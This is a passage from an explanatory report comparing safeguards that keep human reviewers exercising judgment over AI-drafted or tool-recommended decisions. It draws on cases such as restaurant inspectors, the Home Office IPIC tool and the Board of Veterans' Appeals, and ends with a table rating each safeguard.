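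The programme also led inspectors to record 17 to 19 percent more violations when they worked alone, based on more than 28,000 solo inspections by both groups. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite restaurants, so the group also became more consistent.

More citations aren't necessarily more accurate ones, but some of what the inspectors learned would help them find real hazards. One veteran inspector always asked deli managers to take their meat slicer apart, because a slicer that looks spotless can be filthy inside. Ho writes that three colleagues mentioned learning from this inspector. The county later made peer review routine for all inspectors, every month or two. Even so, Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that substantial differences between inspectors remained.

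Several things could explain why this worked and the veterans' audit did not. Both inspectors had to commit to a score before talking, and either might turn out to be wrong, whereas a judge at the Board just received a memorandum. The inspectors' disagreements were used in training, while the Board's errors went into a statistic that its managers wanted to keep high. The trial tested the joint visits, discussions and training as a package, so it can't show which mattered most.

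Inspectors also don't sign drafts, so the trial is only indirect evidence about people who do. An office could copy the trial by having two referees decide the same file separately and then compare their reasons. Doing this one day a week would take a fifth of each person's working time, while one day a month would take about 5 percent.

### The effort of disagreeing

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what immigration officials should do next and about whom. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, reports in its article *Automating the hostile environment* that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

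The Home Office describes the tool, IPIC, as much less powerful than campaigners fear. In ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it says that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that staff are "encouraged to reject" unsuitable ones. An accepted recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in another system, but this extra step is data entry and doesn't require the official to reconsider whether the recommendation was right.

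Neither side gives the share of recommendations that officials accept, so the effect of the design is unknown, but the incentive is easy to work out. If an official gets 60 recommendations a day, doubts 6 of them, and needs five minutes to write each explanation, acting on those doubts takes half an hour, while ignoring them takes no extra time. Requiring the same explanation for all 60 would take five hours and produce a lot of copied text. Requiring a single line naming the deciding fact for every recommendation, at 30 seconds each, would take half an hour in total and make accepting and rejecting equally easy.

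If staff never had to explain their decisions, accepting and rejecting a recommendation would also take equal effort. But the organisation would not learn why staff reject recommendations, and it needs those reasons to find faults in the tool.

Having to justify rejections in writing takes time, and it may also make officials afraid to reject. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. If only rejections require a written reason, an official who wrongly rejects something has signed an explanation of the mistake, while one who wrongly accepts something can blame the tool. Requiring one-line reasons for both choices would at least expose officials to blame equally.

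Restaurant inspections offer some evidence that people object less when an objection has bigger consequences. After the Seattle trial, the county began to post ratings at restaurants, so a citation could now publicly damage a business. Ho and Elias report that inspectors then cited fewer critical violations, which they interpret as greater leniency because independent observers found no appreciable change in the risks. The inspectors were judging restaurants rather than a machine's advice, but like reviewers of AI output, they could avoid trouble by letting something pass.

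The veterans' audit had the same imbalance. A reviewer who reported an error had to defend the finding before the whole team, while a reviewer who let one pass had nothing more to do.

### Several signatures

A second signature helps if the second reviewer checks the draft independently. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong drafts and misses 40 percent. If a second reviewer is just as good, and their misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. But each may relax because the other is also checking. If each then caught only 35 percent, both would miss 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 percent, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

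In mammography, independent second readers found more cancers, but those who could see the first reader's decision were more likely to agree with it. In Louisiana, three judges' names appeared on rulings that none of them had checked. The EU's AI Act guards against reviewers relying on each other by requiring separate confirmations for certain biometric matches, so a second name on the same form would not be enough.

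Ho describes another check, in which federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly in the 1960s to discuss the sentences they were about to impose. Theodore Levin, a Michigan judge, reported that the meetings affected the sentence in a third of cases. This suggests that the judges were listening to each other, since people who defer to whoever has the case would rarely change anything. But Levin was describing his own project, and the changes may not all have been improvements.

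The voting rule also affects how many errors reviewers stop. Suppose five people check a draft that contains an error, and each has a 40 percent chance of recognising it. If one objection is enough to stop the draft, they will stop it 92 percent of the time. If a majority has to recognise the error independently, they will stop it only 32 percent of the time. Discussion can improve on that, because someone who noticed the error can convince the rest. Even so, a majority rule suits a group that wants few false alarms. The Board's quality team had the job of finding mistakes, but it used a majority rule and also required its chief's agreement.

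Some courts save time by using panels only for difficult cases. The court that hears veterans' appeals generally assigns a panel when the outcome is reasonably debatable, and otherwise one judge may decide. This works as long as someone reads every case closely enough to recognise the debatable ones, which did not happen in Louisiana.

### Caseloads and minimum times

Limiting caseloads seems like an obvious safeguard because reviewers need time to read a file before they can judge it, but it is hard to say how many errors a limit would prevent. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that the Board of Veterans' Appeals increased its output by 62 percent, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and still claimed an accuracy rate of 94 percent. If that rate were trustworthy, it would suggest that the Board had been far too slow before. But the rate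 excludes every debatable error, so it could easily miss the effects of haste.

The experiments on time pressure gave mixed results, and their tasks took seconds or minutes, so they are a poor guide to how many files a referee can handle in a week.

Low caseloads aren't enough to keep reviewers judging either. The Louisiana court had the lightest load of the state's five appeals courts when its judges stopped reading prisoners' petitions. Extra time does help people who are trying to read, and other safeguards may depend on it. For example, asking people to form their own view first can backfire when they are rushed.

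Limiting caseloads can also make people wait longer for a decision. The Board issued 103,245 decisions in the 2023 fiscal year and ended it with 208,155 appeals pending, about two years' work. If it cut every judge's caseload by a third without hiring anyone, the same backlog would take three years. In one quarter of 2016, 7 percent of the cases the department counted as resolved had ended because the veteran died. An agency that limits caseloads therefore has to hire more reviewers or decide which cases need less attention.

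A minimum review time is easier to set up. Software could block a reviewer from signing off until the file has been open for, say, ten minutes. This would prevent batch denials like Cigna's, but a reviewer could open the file and answer email until the time was up. It would also waste time on easy cases. It makes more sense to use the minimum to alert managers, who can ask why someone has signed off on fifty long files in an hour.

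### Telling people who or what drafted the decision

Disclosing that a tool was used helps the people affected check the result, though it can't make a reviewer read the file. A claimant who learns that software summarised her file knows to compare the summary with her own papers. Otherwise she may assume that an official read everything. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* argues that migrants can't challenge IPIC and a second Home Office tool if they don't know about them. The group formally complained to the ICO in August 2025. It also says that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A migrant could correct such a record more easily than any official, but only if they knew that a tool was using it.

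Getting the information can be slow. Privacy International needed a year of requests to learn how IPIC works, and the Home Office still withheld some details. The ICO upheld the refusal in November 2024, accepting that people could use those details to avoid having their cases prioritised for enforcement. That argument applies to the tool's criteria, but it is much weaker for the share of recommendations that officials reject or the share of those rejections that turn out to be right, since neither figure would help anyone evade the rules.

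Outside groups provide some oversight. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) cites the Public Law Project's public register of automated government, which lists many uses of technology by the Home Office in asylum cases. People can learn from a register that a tool exists, but not what the official did with the tool's advice in their case.

A standard label has the same limitation. If every letter is labelled "prepared with AI and reviewed by an officer", the label won't show which letters the officer read. Data about many decisions are more useful to outsiders. Researchers could test the veterans' audit only because they obtained hundreds of thousands of case records that no outsider had been able to use before, and internal documents they requested under freedom of information law. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States,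 which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies disclose how their quality checks work and consider releasing case data with the names removed. The Regulatory Review article explains that this would let outsiders check whether the systems achieve their aims.

### Appeals

In an appeal, the person who knows the facts best and has the most reason to complain asks someone who had no part in signing the decision to review it. This is a good way to correct a mistake that someone has noticed and is able to contest. Appeals are much less useful for learning how reviewers handle the decisions that nobody appeals.

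Arnold told Congress that veterans leave more than 92 percent of the Board's decisions unappealed, and he offered this as a sign of quality. But many of those veterans had little reason to appeal, because by his own account about a third of decisions grant at least some relief, and the Board sends many other cases back to the department for more work. Of the rest, some veterans surely accepted a correct refusal, while others may have been too ill, tired or poorly advised to continue, and the figure includes both groups.

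His numbers also fit badly with the Board's accuracy goal of 92 percent, which GAO says it generally met. In a year with 100,000 decisions, that rate would mean about 8,000 with errors. The court sends back about 78 percent of at most 8,000 appeals, or roughly 6,200 cases. If the two figures measured the same thing, only about 1,800 errors would remain among the other 92,000 decisions, a rate of 2 percent compared with 78 percent in the cases that veterans appealed. Lawyers do choose strong cases, but a gap this large probably means that the Board's audit misses faults that the department's own lawyers later concede.

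Appeals might still keep reviewers careful if the results reached them and changed how they worked. This seems to have happened very little at the Board. The court sent back about 80 percent of appealed decisions over three fiscal years, often for the same kind of fault, and GAO found that the Board had not fully analysed why. The Board tracked the court's decisions and trained its staff on them, but it had no systematic evidence on whether the training helped.

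Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) draw a broader lesson from civil courts, where many people without a lawyer face an opponent who has one. They argue that fairness can't depend only on rights that help only the people able to use them, and that courts must also design processes that get decisions right in the first place. This matters even more for AI drafts, because a system that makes the same mistake in a thousand cases may provoke only a few dozen appeals, and correcting those one at a time would leave most of the thousand people with the wrong result.

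### Staff who report that nobody is reading

Colleagues often know long before outsiders do that a reviewer has stopped exercising judgment, as they did at the Louisiana court. Legal protection against dismissal might have led someone there to speak up sooner. It would not have guaranteed a response, since no judge faced discipline after the staff director's letters.

In 2017, while they still had their jobs, about 100 of the veterans' lawyers sent congressional committees a statement saying they had lost confidence in the Board. They blamed a higher production quota, "gross mismanagement" and poor training. The next year the Board raised its output by 62 percent. The complaint may have had effects that took longer to appear, but it didn't stop the change the lawyers were complaining about.

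While running the quality reviews, Ames came to suspect that they weren't helping veterans. This was only his impression until he and his co-authors tested it against the Board's records. His experience suggests that someone who reports that reviewers have stopped reading needs to reach a body that can pull a sample of signed decisions and compare them with the files. Otherwise, managers can respond to the report by citing an accuracy rate.

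### Warnings and reminders

Telling people to stay alert is the easiest safeguard, and the EU's AI Act partly relies on it. But Google DeepMind's raters, who had received a warning, and the doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a course, still did worse when the advice was wrong. Such instruction therefore isn't enough, and whether it helps at all is unclear because neither experiment included a group without it.

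The Board of Veterans' Appeals also tried reminders, sending its judges and lawyers a monthly digest of the errors its audit had found, with recommended solutions. GAO found that certain errors, such as sending cases back unnecessarily, were still among the most common from 2020 to 2022. There was no comparison group of judges who didn't get the digest, so these errors might have been even more common without it.

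Reminders to use judgment probably help least when the rest of the job discourages it. Home Office guidance encourages officials to reject unsuitable recommendations, but the software reportedly requires an explanation only when they reject one. Training that gives people something specific to do differently, like the targeted course for Pakistani judges, is more promising, although nobody tested whether those judges became better at catching a wrong draft.

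### The safeguards compared

In the table, "unsettled" means the cases and experiments suggest how a safeguard might work but don't isolate its effect on reviewers.

| Verdict | Safeguard | Main evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to work | Peer review, with separate scores and then discussion | Inspectors recorded 17–19% more violations in a randomised trial | They inspected restaurants and did not sign drafts |
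| Shown to work | A second reviewer who works independently | A second mammogram reader raised cancers found from 616 to 698 | False alarms also rose, from 2,312 to 2,842 |
| Shown to do little | Audits that count only undebatable errors and leave correction optional | No appreciable effect on appeals or reversals in nearly 600,000 veterans' cases | Can't rule out that the audit deterred errors in all drafts |
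| Shown to do little | Extra signatures from people who rely on one another | Three Louisiana judges' names on rulings that none of them had checked | One court, with no comparison group |
| Shown to do little | Appeals, as a way to keep reviewers careful | About 80% of appealed veterans' decisions sent back over three years | One agency; appeals still correct individual cases |
| Unsettled | Equal effort for accepting and rejecting | Home Office tool reportedly demands reasons only for rejections | No published acceptance rates |
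| Unsettled | Caseload limits and minimum review times | Mixed results from short experiments on time pressure | Tasks lasted seconds or minutes |
| Unsettled | Disclosure of who or what drafted | Case records let researchers expose the weak veterans' audit | Shows a benefit to outsiders, not a change in reviewers |
| Unsettled | Protection for staff who report | Insiders knew of the problems in Louisiana and at the veterans' board | Neither case tests legal protection |
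| Unsettled | Warnings and reminders | Warned raters and trained doctors still did worse with wrong advice | No comparison with people who had no warning or training |
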